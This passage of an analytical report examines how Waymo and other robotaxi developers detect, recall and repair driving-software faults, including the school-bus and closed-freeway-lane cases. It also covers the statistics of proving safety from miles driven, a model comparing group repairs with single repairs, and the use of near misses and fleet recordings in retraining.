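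| What failed | Detection or response | Response: the car slowed but did not stop | Response: the car did not keep to the order once the officer was hidden |
| What Waymo changed | Driving software | Maps and weather limits, with a final remedy to follow | Driving software |
| When the change covered the fleet | 26 December 2024 | 20 April 2026 (restrictions only) | 6 November 2026 |
| Delay since the earliest dated event | Just over two years | 16 days, or none from the event in the filing | Six months |
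| Recall filed | 12 May 2025 | Between 30 April and 6 May 2026, depending on the source | 19 November 2026 |

### Hours to restrict, months to change behaviour

Waymo restricted its cars' routes within hours of the second San Antonio flood, but took months to change how its cars respond to a hidden officer. A restriction needs no retraining because staff only mark roads on a map or set a weather limit, without changing how the car drives.

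New behaviour affects journeys that were going well. A car that stops for all standing water will block traffic at every large puddle. A car that waits for a hidden officer to reappear needs a way to tell that the officer has left, or it may never move. Engineers have to resolve these problems and then run regression tests on everything the old software could do.

Staff can restrict cars from a road that often floods, but they can't predict every junction where the lights will fail and an officer may start directing traffic. A first restriction can also be too narrow. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo limited its freeway driving on 6 November 2026 because cars were entering closed lanes, and that three more cars did so on 9 November.

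A car's behaviour can sometimes be changed in days rather than months. In December 2023, Waymo cars collided twice with a pickup truck that was being towed. Waymo (2024) explained that the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions, and that the software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo told the police about the collisions on 11 December and began sending out a repair nine days later, on 20 December. The situation was narrow and easy to describe, and the company knew the cause within days. The gates and chains varied more, and Waymo worked through them in a series of updates.

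These cases are too few to establish a typical repair time. Recalls also leave out weaknesses that developers repaired without declaring a defect, and those repairs may have been quicker.

### What a recall's filing date records

Recall filing dates give the wrong timing for these repairs. Waymo had already begun work on the chains and gates repair when NHTSA opened its inquiry. It filed the recall about a year later, 137 days after the repair had reached every car. By contrast, it filed the flood recall before the final remedy existed.

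A company files a recall after a decision about its legal duties. In the chains and gates case, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 1 May 2025 "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations", and the company filed 11 days later, long after the engineering was finished. AutoSpies attributes the timing of the recall over traffic officers partly to talks between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

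NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) was also filed after the repair. Waymo submitted it on 10 June 2024 to recall software it had replaced on 29 May and a map it had replaced on 4 June. News of a recall can therefore appear after the fault has been fixed in every car on the road.

Even the filing date can be uncertain. The flood report lists a submission date of 6 May 2026, NHTSA's acknowledgement lists 1 May, and The Next Web (2026) lists 30 April. A difference of a few days hardly matters in a two-year delay, but it would matter when comparing companies that each responded within a week.

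The more useful dates are when the first event happened, when engineering work began, when the fix was first released and when the last vehicle received it. The chains and gates filing gives all of these except the start of engineering work, so a reader can't tell how much of the delay came from recognizing the problem and how much from repairing it.

### What crash reports collect and miss

Regulators and outside researchers do not have a company's driving logs, so they depend on crash reports to recognise a pattern. NHTSA requires these reports under its Standing General Order 2021-01, and it cited individual reports when it opened its inquiry into chains and gates. Some of them involved cars with a test driver in which the automated system had switched off moments before the incident.

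NHTSA amended the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies or goes to hospital. They report lesser crashes monthly, and only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Companies that test automated vehicles in California must also report, within 10 days, any collision there that causes damage, injury or death. The California DMV (2026) had received 915 such reports by 9 January 2026.

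Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) is an unofficial copy of a federal report that probably describes the 8 May crash. The month and the sequence of events match, but the public version omits the day. According to the report, the crash happened in Austin at 10:01 a.m. in cloudy weather. The Waymo was moving at 8 mph, inside its ODD and with the automated system engaged. No airbag opened and nobody reported an injury, but tow trucks removed both cars, so Waymo had to report the crash within five days.

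According to the narrative, the Waymo stopped and, "after cross traffic cleared, proceeded into the intersection". An officer had directed the other car to enter. The report does not make clear why the Waymo moved off, whether it had recognised the signal to stop, or whether it had lost sight of the officer. An analyst with only this report could not tell a perception failure from a response failure, and would have no reason to suspect a fault in the system's memory.

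The order is also limited to crashes, so it does not cover a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. All 11 closed-lane entries that Waymo disclosed in November 2026 also ended without a collision. For failures like these, the second delay may depend on whether a bystander was filming. NHTSA opened its school-bus inquiry after a media report of one robotaxi passing a stopped bus.

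Reports under the order don't include the miles the fleet drove. If the number of gate collisions doubles in a year, the software may have become worse or the fleet may have grown. To tell which, an analyst needs mileage from another source, preferably broken down by city and road type.

### Showing that one repair worked

After an update has reached every car, the developer still has to find out whether it worked. The 16 listed collisions with chains and gates came at an average of one every 46 days. If the update left that rate unchanged, the chance of going 138 days without such a collision would be 5%. Waymo happened to file its recall 137 days after the update had reached the whole fleet, so having no such collisions by then would have been reasonable evidence of some improvement.

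To show with the same confidence that the repair had removed at least 90% of these collisions, the fleet would have to go ten times as long without one, or nearly four years. A growing fleet shortens this wait because it passes more gates each day. Waymo claims in its filing that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gives no collision rate from before or after the update.

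For the hidden officer, there is only one known collision to compare against. Waymo filed that recall 13 days after completing the update, and 13 days without another collision would have been likely even if the update had done nothing. Better evidence would be how often a car loses sight of an officer who has stopped it, and how often it then stays stopped.

If the flood restriction works, the cars will rarely encounter deep water on fast roads, so ordinary driving will provide little evidence about how they would behave there. Waymo would have to test a final remedy on closed roads or in simulation before lifting the restriction.

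Some repairs remain in doubt long after they are completed. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times) reported in November 2026 that NHTSA was investigating whether a software remedy completed a year earlier had worked.

### Miles without a death

The same arithmetic applies to the safety of a whole system. Let λ be the number of deaths per mile among human drivers. A fleet exactly as deadly as they are has a chance of e^(−λn) of driving n miles without a death. For 95% confidence that the fleet is no deadlier, that chance must be no more than 5%:

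e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = 2.996/λ ≈ 3/λ

The US rate in 2024 was about 1.2 deaths per hundred million miles. Under the statistical rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it matches this rate. One death would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles, and two would raise it to 525 million.

Kalra and Paddock made this calculation for the research organisation RAND in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

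Measuring a death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars 400 years. At the human rate, about 96 people would die over that distance, and chance alone moves that count by up to about 19, or 20%, in either direction. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them.

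Robotaxi fleets are now larger than the 100 cars in that example. At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would cover 275 million miles in about two years and eight months, and 8.8 billion in about 85 years. Its weekly mileage is probably higher now, because its recalls covered 4,488 vehicles in November 2026.

Waymo has driven a little over 200 million driverless miles, still short of the 250 million needed. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving one of its cars, that distance would only rule out death rates above 1.5 per hundred million miles, which is higher than the US average. The US average is also an easy benchmark for a city robotaxi to beat, because it includes fast rural roads and drunk drivers. If the fair comparison were half the national rate, the required distance would double.

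A system much safer than human drivers can also fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles, so it would have a 78% chance of at least one death and would then miss the target. Missing the target is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is dangerous.

### What an update does to old mileage

These calculations assume that the fleet's software stays the same, but repairs keep changing it. If an update keeps or lowers the old death rate, λ_old, but adds new failures that cause δ deaths per mile, the new rate is at most λ_old + δ. Mileage from before the update helps put an upper bound on λ_old, but only mileage since the update can do so for δ.

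Waymo's driverless software releases of 29 May and 7 November 2024 were 23 weeks apart. At two million miles a week, more than Waymo was driving at the time, a fleet would cover 46 million miles between two such releases. If nobody died, the rule of three would give an upper bound on δ of 6.5 deaths per hundred million miles, more than five times the US average for all causes. Any release in between would weaken the evidence further.

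New failures of this kind do occur. A software release on 20 August 2025 introduced the school-bus fault described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles the month before, but that driving could not have exposed the fault because it was not yet in the software.

It would be too strict to discard all the old mileage, since most updates leave most behaviour alone. A developer could count each old mile as a fraction w of a new one:

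effective miles = new miles + w × old miles

If 200 million old miles are given a weight w of 0.5 and added to 46 million new ones, the effective total is 146 million. Good regression tests can justify a higher w, but δ comes largely from situations that nobody thought to test. Choosing w therefore means judging how well the developer understands its own changes.

Developers can judge an update sooner from minor crashes. At Liu and Feng's rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles for human drivers, ten weeks of driving at two million miles a week would result in 38 crashes. A fleet that usually has 80% fewer would have about eight, so developers would probably notice within a few months if an update doubled its crash rate. They could still miss a new fault that is deadly but rare, because it would barely change the average.

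## Whether repairing one failure prevents the next

Waymo repaired its school-bus fault in November 2025, and a year later NHTSA was still asking whether the repair had worked. In June 2026 the company also changed how its cars handle closed freeway lanes, but by October cars were entering closed lanes again. When a failure comes back, the repair may not have worked, or a different fault may be producing the same behaviour.

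### How the school-bus fault arose

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. According to the recall filing that NHTSA published as 25E084, this design caused problems at stopped school buses only after the 20 August 2025 release changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car yielding to a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

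The failure was in how the cars responded to the buses. They had slowed or stopped, but a wrong prediction then led the planner to cancel a correct stop.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first event that Waymo later traced to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an event in Atlanta on the same date. A Waymo car stopped beside a bus, drove around its front and then passed along its left side while students were getting off on the right. The two accounts may describe the same car. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

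Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month while analysing a rise in how often its cars passed stopped school buses. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to send out a repair without waiting for the next regular release. The repair reached the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. It made the cars prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over clearing another vehicle's path. Waymo linked the fault to no collisions and to 12 traffic citations, dated from 25 September to 14 November.

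### A year of further violations

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at these stops. Austin's school district told NHTSA that five more incidents had occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, because the rollout lasted until 17 November. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo declined. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district described a car passing a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

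Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the district had counted 20 incidents in that school year by early January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, noted two more, on 12 and 14 January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on 12 January, the car stopped and drove on only after a remote assistant in another state wrongly told it that this was not a school bus with active signals. The November update had changed the car's priorities, so it could not have prevented the assistant's mistake. Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. This is consistent with Waymo's view that humans drive poorly, but driving better than humans is a much weaker standard than removing the fault.

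On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), based on NHTSA's document, reports that the agency had identified "a large number of reported incidents" and that most happened after 17 November 2025. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the same finding. The total is not public. The Straits Times reported Waymo's response that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

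NHTSA's finding is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the cars drove with the fault for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and another 17 weeks passed before mid-March. If the update removed 40% of weekly incidents, about ten would still occur after it for every nine before. If it removed 90%, fewer than two would occur after it for every nine before, or about five if the count ran until November 2026. A majority of incidents after the update would therefore fit a partial repair well, but is hard to reconcile with a 90% repair unless Waymo's driving near school buses roughly doubled or schools reported a larger share of incidents.

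Waymo's reply is also limited evidence, because a car receives a citation only if someone sees or records the violation and acts on it, and few school buses run in summer. Even so, the cars have probably improved, since they went from 12 citations in about seven weeks to none in eight months. But Waymo also implies that citations continued for some months after the November 2025 update, so later changes may account for much of the improvement.

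To settle the question, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met before and after each update, how many they passed illegally, and what caused each violation. The original repair may have worked as designed if most of the later violations came from remote assistants' answers, but not if cars were still driving on to get out of a bus's way.

### Closed freeway lanes

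NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another filing by Waymo, lists six freeway failures, the first in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April. The cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' ability to recognise closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the system may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger, Elliot Slade, described a similar drive that month. He said he saw construction signs, lights and police ahead, and the car sped up.

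Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began installing a software remedy on 16 June. The remedy helped cars recognize work zones and gave work zones more weight relative to other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a work zone, which would limit the danger if it had entered by mistake. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June.

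Eight more incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' summary of the filing for recall 26E086. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on US Route 101, and another that had tried to pass highway patrol cars slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The department noted that these incidents came after the corrective actions that followed the May events. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo filed the recall on 19 November, and The Straits Times reported that the company was still working on a remedy.

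| | 11 and 19 April | 18 May | 1 October to 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars or incidents | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| What happened | Cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix | Cars drove between cones in the Bay Area | Cars entered closed freeway lanes |
| Cause given by Waymo | The system did not recognise the signs | Wrong priorities, failure to recognise the work zone, or both | "Unusual circumstances", in press accounts |
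| What failed | Perception | Planning, perception or both | Not stated |
| Waymo's response | Temporary restriction and better awareness of closures | Restriction, then new software in June | No freeway driving until a remedy is ready |

The similar totals before and after the June remedy are weak evidence about whether it reduced the risk. Waymo listed 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. But 12 of the 13 earlier entries happened on two days, when several cars running the same software met similar closures, so the 13 entries are closer to two or three independent events. Waymo may also have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn.

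The two sets of incidents may have different causes. The June recall covered Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recall also covers the sixth. Recall 26E086 lists no incident between late June and October, so the remedy may have worked for three months before a later release undid it, or it may never have covered the kind of closure involved in the autumn incidents. Waymo could find out which by simulating the autumn scenes with the software it released in June. If that version also enters the closed lanes, the remedy never covered them, and if it stays out, a later change is the more likely cause.

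### Repairing a whole group at once

When repairs are this narrow, a developer can try to remove the whole class of failures instead. Chang and colleagues, mostly at the chip company NVIDIA, compared the two approaches mathematically in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In each round of their model, one of M scenarios occurs, and the scenarios are divided into K groups of equal size. A repair succeeds with probability p_R if it targets a single scenario and p_P if it targets a whole group.

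The expected number of rounds before everything works is:

One scenario at a time: (M / p_R) × H_M

One group at a time: (K / p_P) × H_K

H_M is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M from the coupon collector's problem. Dividing by p_R or p_P accounts for failed attempts.

Suppose 1,000 scenarios fall into 50 groups of 20, and repairs succeed 90% of the time on a single scenario but only 30% of the time on a group. The harmonic numbers H_1000 and H_50 are about 7.485 and 4.499, so repairing one scenario at a time takes about 8,317 rounds and repairing one group at a time takes about 750. Repairing groups would still take fewer rounds if only 3% of attempts on a group succeeded.

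The group method's advantage comes from the size of the groups. If every scenario is its own group, K equals M and the group method takes 24,952 rounds, three times as long as repairing scenarios singly, because each attempt is less likely to succeed and still repairs only one scenario. At these success rates, the two methods take equally long at about 382 groups, or between two and three scenarios per group.

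Chang and colleagues also calculate the expected backlog, the number of scenarios on which the developer has seen the system fail but has not yet repaired. After t rounds it is:

One scenario at a time: M × [(1 − p_R/M)^t − (1 − 1/M)^t]

One group at a time: M × [(1 − p_P/K)^t − (1 − p_P/K − (1 − p_P)/M)^t]

In the first formula, the first term inside the brackets is the chance that a scenario remains unrepaired, and the second is the chance that it has not yet come up. The difference is the chance that the developer knows about the scenario but has not repaired it. The second formula does the same subtraction for groups.

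| | Single repairs | Group repairs, K = 50 | Group repairs, K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds until everything works | 8,317 | 750 | 24,952 |
| Largest expected backlog | 39 | 41 | 418 |
| Round in which the backlog peaks | 1,053 | 157 | 1,719 |
| Backlog after 1,000 rounds | 39 | 1 | 373 |

With 50 groups, the backlog at first grows faster than it does with single repairs, because 70% of group repairs fail. It falls below the single-repair backlog after about 360 rounds and almost disappears by round 1,000. Chang and colleagues describe the peak backlog as orders of magnitude smaller under group repair, but with these values the two peaks are nearly equal, and the benefit is that the backlog clears much sooner.

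They also claim that the group method's backlog is no worse even when K equals M. Their own formulas contradict this whenever p_P is lower than p_R, which they assume. In that case the two expressions differ only in their first terms, and the group method's first term is always larger. A developer who groups scenarios badly can therefore end up with a larger backlog than one who doesn't group them at all.

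### Where the groups come from

Chang and colleagues propose that developers find the groups with a "test space", a map of the conditions a system must handle. Developers build it from written requirements, such as a state's driving handbook or NHTSA's guidance, before looking at any driving data. A language model can help extract factors from those documents, such as yielding to public service vehicles or driving in low visibility. Developers then represent the factors as points in a mathematical space or as a network of related conditions.

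When a car fails, software extracts the factors present in the recording and places the failure on the map. Several failures close together suggest a shared weakness, even if the scenes look different. The developer can place the training data on the same map. If the data is sparse around the weakness, the model probably needs more data there. If it is plentiful, more of the same may not help, and the problem may lie in the model or how it learns.

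The test space is a proposal rather than a working tool. Chang and colleagues list six open problems, including finding all the factors, representing them mathematically and identifying them in a recording. The calculation of 750 rounds applies only once someone has solved these problems. They report no experiment in which using a test space improved a driving system.

Waymo's school-bus fault is hard to classify. An engineer could group it with the remote assistant's mistake, under "stopping for school buses", or with encounters with fire engines and public buses, under "moving out of another vehicle's way". The stated cause supports the second grouping, but a school district would naturally choose the first. Waymo describes only a repair for school buses and some other improvements around them, so it is unclear whether the company checked how the same reasoning affected its cars near other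 priority vehicles.

### Testing the other assumptions

The assumption that groups are equal in size matters more than Chang and colleagues suggest. They write that it is only for clarity and does not affect the qualitative comparison. But suppose there are still 50 groups, with 951 of the 1,000 scenarios in one large group and the other 49 unrelated to anything. The developer can repair the large group quickly, but each of the other 49 scenarios comes up in only one round in 1,000, and each attempt to repair it has a 30% chance of success. The expected total is about 14,900 rounds, well above the 8,317 for single repairs.

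A sensible developer would not use group methods for a scenario that has no group. With a 90% success rate for the 49 isolated scenarios, the total falls to about 5,000 rounds. Grouping still helps in this case, but the saving is far less than elevenfold, and the isolated scenarios account for nearly all of the remaining work.

The model also assumes that every scenario is equally likely, but road conditions differ greatly in frequency, which can favour group repair. If one scenario comes up once in 100 rounds and a related one once in 100,000, a group repair prompted by the common scenario can fix the rare one long before it comes up. If every scenario in a group is rare, the developer still has to wait for the first failure.

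Each scenario in the model belongs to exactly one group, but Chang and colleagues break their own example, a fire engine parked across a highway at night, into three factors. If a car must handle all three to stop safely, repairing its response to flashing lights will not be enough while it still detects objects poorly in the dark. The developer may have to repair several groups before the car can handle that one scenario.

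Finally, the model assumes that no repair breaks anything else. Suppose each retraining attempt also makes the system fail in an average of b scenarios it used to handle. Single repairs remove an average of 0.9 failures per attempt, so they stop making progress once b reaches 0.9. Group repairs remove up to six at first (30% of 20), so they can initially make progress at a higher b. But a change meant to affect 20 scenarios will probably disturb more of the system's other behaviour than a change aimed at one, so b may be higher for group repairs.

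### The fire engine and the school bus

Chang and colleagues cite two crashes to support their argument. In 2023, a vehicle crashed fatally into a parked fire engine. In 2025, they write, the "same AV system" had a potentially fatal crash involving a parked school bus. They conclude that the developer patched the first failure without addressing its underlying cause, which they identify as public service vehicles stopped in traffic with pedestrians nearby.

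The news articles they cite describe something different. One is about a Tesla that hit a fire engine in Walnut Creek, California. Tesla said the car was on Autopilot. The other is about a staged test in which a Tesla Model Y driving on FSD knocked down child-sized dummies. Autopilot and FSD are different products, and both versions required a driver to supervise.

The claim that Tesla had patched the fire-engine failure is also an inference. Chang and colleagues base it on the lack of further reports of such crashes, but they are rare enough that a gap in reports could be due to chance. The two events are equally compatible with a narrow patch that failed to generalise, separate faults in two systems, or no patch at all.

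Waymo's cases are better evidence because one company operated the cars and described both the faults and the remedies. They show that a car can repeat a dangerous action after its developer has completed a repair, but neither case yet shows that the original cause remained.

### How retraining goes wrong

A repair can fail because the model learns a shortcut, a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. If every new recording of a fire engine blocking a lane was made at night with the engine's lights flashing, the model can fit all of them by learning to stop for flashing lights in the dark. It will then pass a test on similar recordings but drive towards a fire engine parked across the lane at noon with its lights off. It may also brake needlessly for a flashing beacon beside an open road.

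To detect this, the developer has to separate the two features by testing the model on scenes with a blocked lane and no flashing lights, and on scenes with flashing lights and a clear lane. Scenes with both features or neither can't show which one the model is using.

Forgetting is a different problem. The same internal numbers in a neural network help to produce many behaviours, so adjusting them for one scene also affects others. Let g_new be the gradient of the error on the new recordings and g_old the gradient on the old ones. Each gradient points in the direction that would increase the error fastest. A small training step of size η against g_new changes the error on the old recordings by approximately:

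−η × (g_old · g_new)

When the dot product in brackets is positive, the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and learning the new scene also reduces the error on the old ones. When the dot product is negative, every step that reduces the error on the new scene increases it on the old ones. For example, training a car to stay out of coned lanes could make it less likely to swerve away from a truck.

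Mixing old recordings with the new ones mainly protects average performance on the old ones. A rare old scene contributes very little to g_old, so the model can lose its ability to handle that scene while its total error on old recordings keeps falling. Repairing a failure on one kind of rare scene can therefore undo an earlier repair on another.

End-to-end training adjusts all the parts with one training signal, so such effects can spread from perception to the chosen path. The training method also matters. AutoVLA's rate of pedestrian collisions in tests more than doubled after open-loop training.

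Dividing the system into separate modules doesn't prevent regressions either. Waymo's school-bus fault arose when a new prediction method interacted with an older rule about priority vehicles. If engineers had tested only how closely the method's forecasts matched real movements, they could have approved the change without noticing its effect on the planner. They needed to test the new method and the older rule together, with a school bus that stayed stopped long enough for the car to classify the bus as being in the way.

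They also needed to run that test many times. Suppose the fault appeared at one school-bus stop in 100. A regression test with 50 such stops would miss it 61% of the time, and the test would need about 300 stops to have a 95% chance of catching it. Road tests during the summer holidays would have included very few school buses.

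## Learning from near misses and fleet recordings

A car that handles a junction badly will usually have several near misses there before it crashes. A developer who collects these near misses can find the weakness sooner than one who waits for a crash, and has more recordings to train on.

The US driving study SHRP2 recorded hundreds of crashes and thousands of near-crashes, according to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025). If a fault causes one collision every 20 million miles and ten near misses for every collision, a fleet of Waymo's size would wait an average of ten weeks for the first collision but only one week for the first near miss.

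Larger counts also give steadier estimates. If events are independent, a count of n varies by chance by about √n, so a rate based on 9 crashes is uncertain by about a third, and a rate based on 900 near misses by about 3%. *Simulating the Unseen* makes a similar argument using Fisher information, a measure of how much data narrows down an unknown quantity. It proposes adding near misses whose crash risk, as estimated by a model, exceeds a threshold. But if the model underestimates a danger, this filter will leave out the recordings that could correct it.

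The number of near misses per crash depends on how the test runs were chosen and on what counts as a near miss. In simulated testing at the University of Michigan, near misses were a thousand times as common as crashes. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports nine collisions and ten near misses in 300 simulated runs designed to provoke failures.

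### Measuring how close it was

Time to collision is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car travelling at 14 metres a second is 12 metres behind a cyclist moving at 4 metres a second, the gap closes at 10 metres a second and the time to collision is 1.2 seconds. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* classifies a run as a near miss if the time to collision drops below 1.5 seconds and no collision occurs.

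Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and another reaching it. If the woman with the bin clears the car's path after 3.0 seconds and the car gets there after 3.8 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds.

Each measure can make a dangerous situation look safe. If the car brakes violently and waits for the woman to cross, the post-encroachment time may be several seconds, although the time to collision was briefly very short. If a car follows two metres behind a truck at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite because the gap is not closing.

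The same paper calculates the deceleration needed to avoid a collision. For an object moving steadily ahead, this is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap, so the car behind the cyclist needs 100/24, or about 4.2 metres per second squared. The paper classes a collision as unavoidable if the vehicle, a truck, needed to decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared, and as a planner failure otherwise. By this test, four of the nine collisions were unavoidable and five were planner failures. But the failure search added noise to sensor readings, so some collisions counted as planner failures may have involved a sound plan based on a wrong position.

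Neither time measure would reliably have detected Waymo's school-bus fault, because a car that illegally passes a bus while nobody is crossing doesn't come close to anyone.

### From near misses to a crash rate

Extreme value theory estimates the frequency of events more extreme than most of the available data. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. In traffic, the extreme event is a post-encroachment time of zero, when both road users reach the same place at the same time.

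The analyst keeps every event below a threshold, say 1.5 seconds, and measures how far below it each one fell. If the threshold is strict enough, these shortfalls approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(shortfall > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the typical size of a shortfall and ξ sets how quickly large ones become rare. A crash is a shortfall of the full 1.5 seconds. With σ at 0.3 seconds and ξ at −0.1, the bracket equals 0.5 and the exponent is 10, so about one near miss in 1,000 should end in a crash. A fleet with 2,000 near misses a year should have about two crashes.

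The answer is very sensitive to ξ:

| ξ, with σ = 0.3 seconds | Share of events below the threshold that are crashes |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | None |
| −0.1 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 in 148 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 58 |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.09, so the same data could fit both a fleet that never crashes and one that crashes once in every 148 near misses. With 2,000, the standard error falls to about 0.02.

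More data doesn't help if crashes and near misses have different causes. Late braking produces outcomes ranging from comfortable to fatal, so the close calls give some information about the collisions. But if a car detects 999 of 1,000 pedestrians and brakes early for each one it detects, those 999 wide margins contain no information about the pedestrian it fails to detect. The method also assumes that events are independent and that conditions stay the same, so an analyst can't simply combine near misses from before and after a software update.

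### Training on near misses

Developers can also train on near misses directly. *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) alternates between training two programs in simulation. One controls a nearby vehicle and learns to force close calls, and the other learns to evade that vehicle and continue its own journey.

University of Michigan researchers made a much larger claim for near misses in a 2026 paper in *Nature Communications*. According to Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, training on crashes and near misses together improved safety performance by 90%. Henry Liu, who directs the university's Mcity test track, argues, as he did in his "curse of rarity" paper, that training needs near misses as well as crashes. He also describes a "seesaw problem", in which training against one failure leads to another.

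The training events came at least partly from simulation. The Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Self-driving cars*, a second university account, describes a system that generates dangerous situations and prioritizes them in training. A photo caption in Michigan Engineering's account also mentions real near misses and gives the gain as "up to 90%".

Neither account gives the baseline for the 90% figure. If the comparison is with software trained only on crashes, the whole gain came from near misses, but if it is with software that had no extra training, most of the gain could have come from crash data. The accounts also don't define safety performance, so the figure may not mean 90% fewer crashes.

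The researchers tested their approach at Mcity, but the accounts don't describe the tests. In the group's earlier track experiments, the test car was real and the surrounding vehicles were virtual (Michigan Engineering, 2023). A virtual vehicle reflects no light, so the car's sensors cannot detect it. If the new tests used the same arrangement, they measured how the car responded to traffic, not whether it perceived the traffic.

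Even a 90% cut in crashes may leave a high crash rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), a separate study at Mcity, tested the open-source driving software Autoware on laps that ended early if the car crashed. It estimated about 3 crashes per thousand miles, some because the car did not yield when it had the right of way. Cutting that rate by 90% would leave about one crash every 3,300 miles. Liu and Feng give a rate of one crash every 526,000 miles for average American drivers, although the two figures may cover different kinds of crash.

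An overall score can also improve while collisions hardly change. *RCG* (2025) trained driving models on scenarios based on real crashes and raised their success rate by an average of 9.2%. Their crash rates were similar to those of the comparison models, and the improvement came from leaving the road less often.

The same pattern appears when a planner learns from its own mistakes. In *RefineDrive*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a planner on its training scenes and used a simulator to find the paths that led to at-fault collisions or left the drivable area. For each bad path, their software searched a store of human paths for a similar one that would be safe in that scene, and used it as a correction. After training on these corrections and a further round of reward-based training, the planner's benchmark score rose from 87.7 to 91.7. Its score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose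 only from 98.6 to 98.7, while its scores for staying in the drivable area and for progress rose from 95.8 to 98.2 and from 81.1 to 87.2, respectively.

### Choosing which recordings to keep

A large fleet records far more than anyone can label, so its software has to select which recordings to save. The simplest method is a trigger, a rule that saves a recording when something measurable happens, such as hard braking or a very short time to collision. Most saved recordings may still be useless. If near misses occur once every 10,000 miles, and the trigger catches 90% of them but also fires needlessly once every 100 miles, fewer than 1% of the saved recordings will show a near miss.

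To find errors that cause no sudden movement, developers can train several models separately and run them on the same recording. If one model labels an object "pedestrian" and another labels it "post", at least one is wrong, and a person should review the recording. Developers can also run a planner silently while a human drives and save the moments when its choice differs from the driver's. Comparing models doesn't reveal mistakes that they all make, and shared mistakes are likely if the models learned from the same data.

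In active learning, the training system uses such signals to decide which examples need an expert's answer. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, apply this while the vehicle is moving. Several models predict what will happen next, and the system combines their predictions into a risk score:

F = β × predicted safety cost + (1 − β) × model uncertainty

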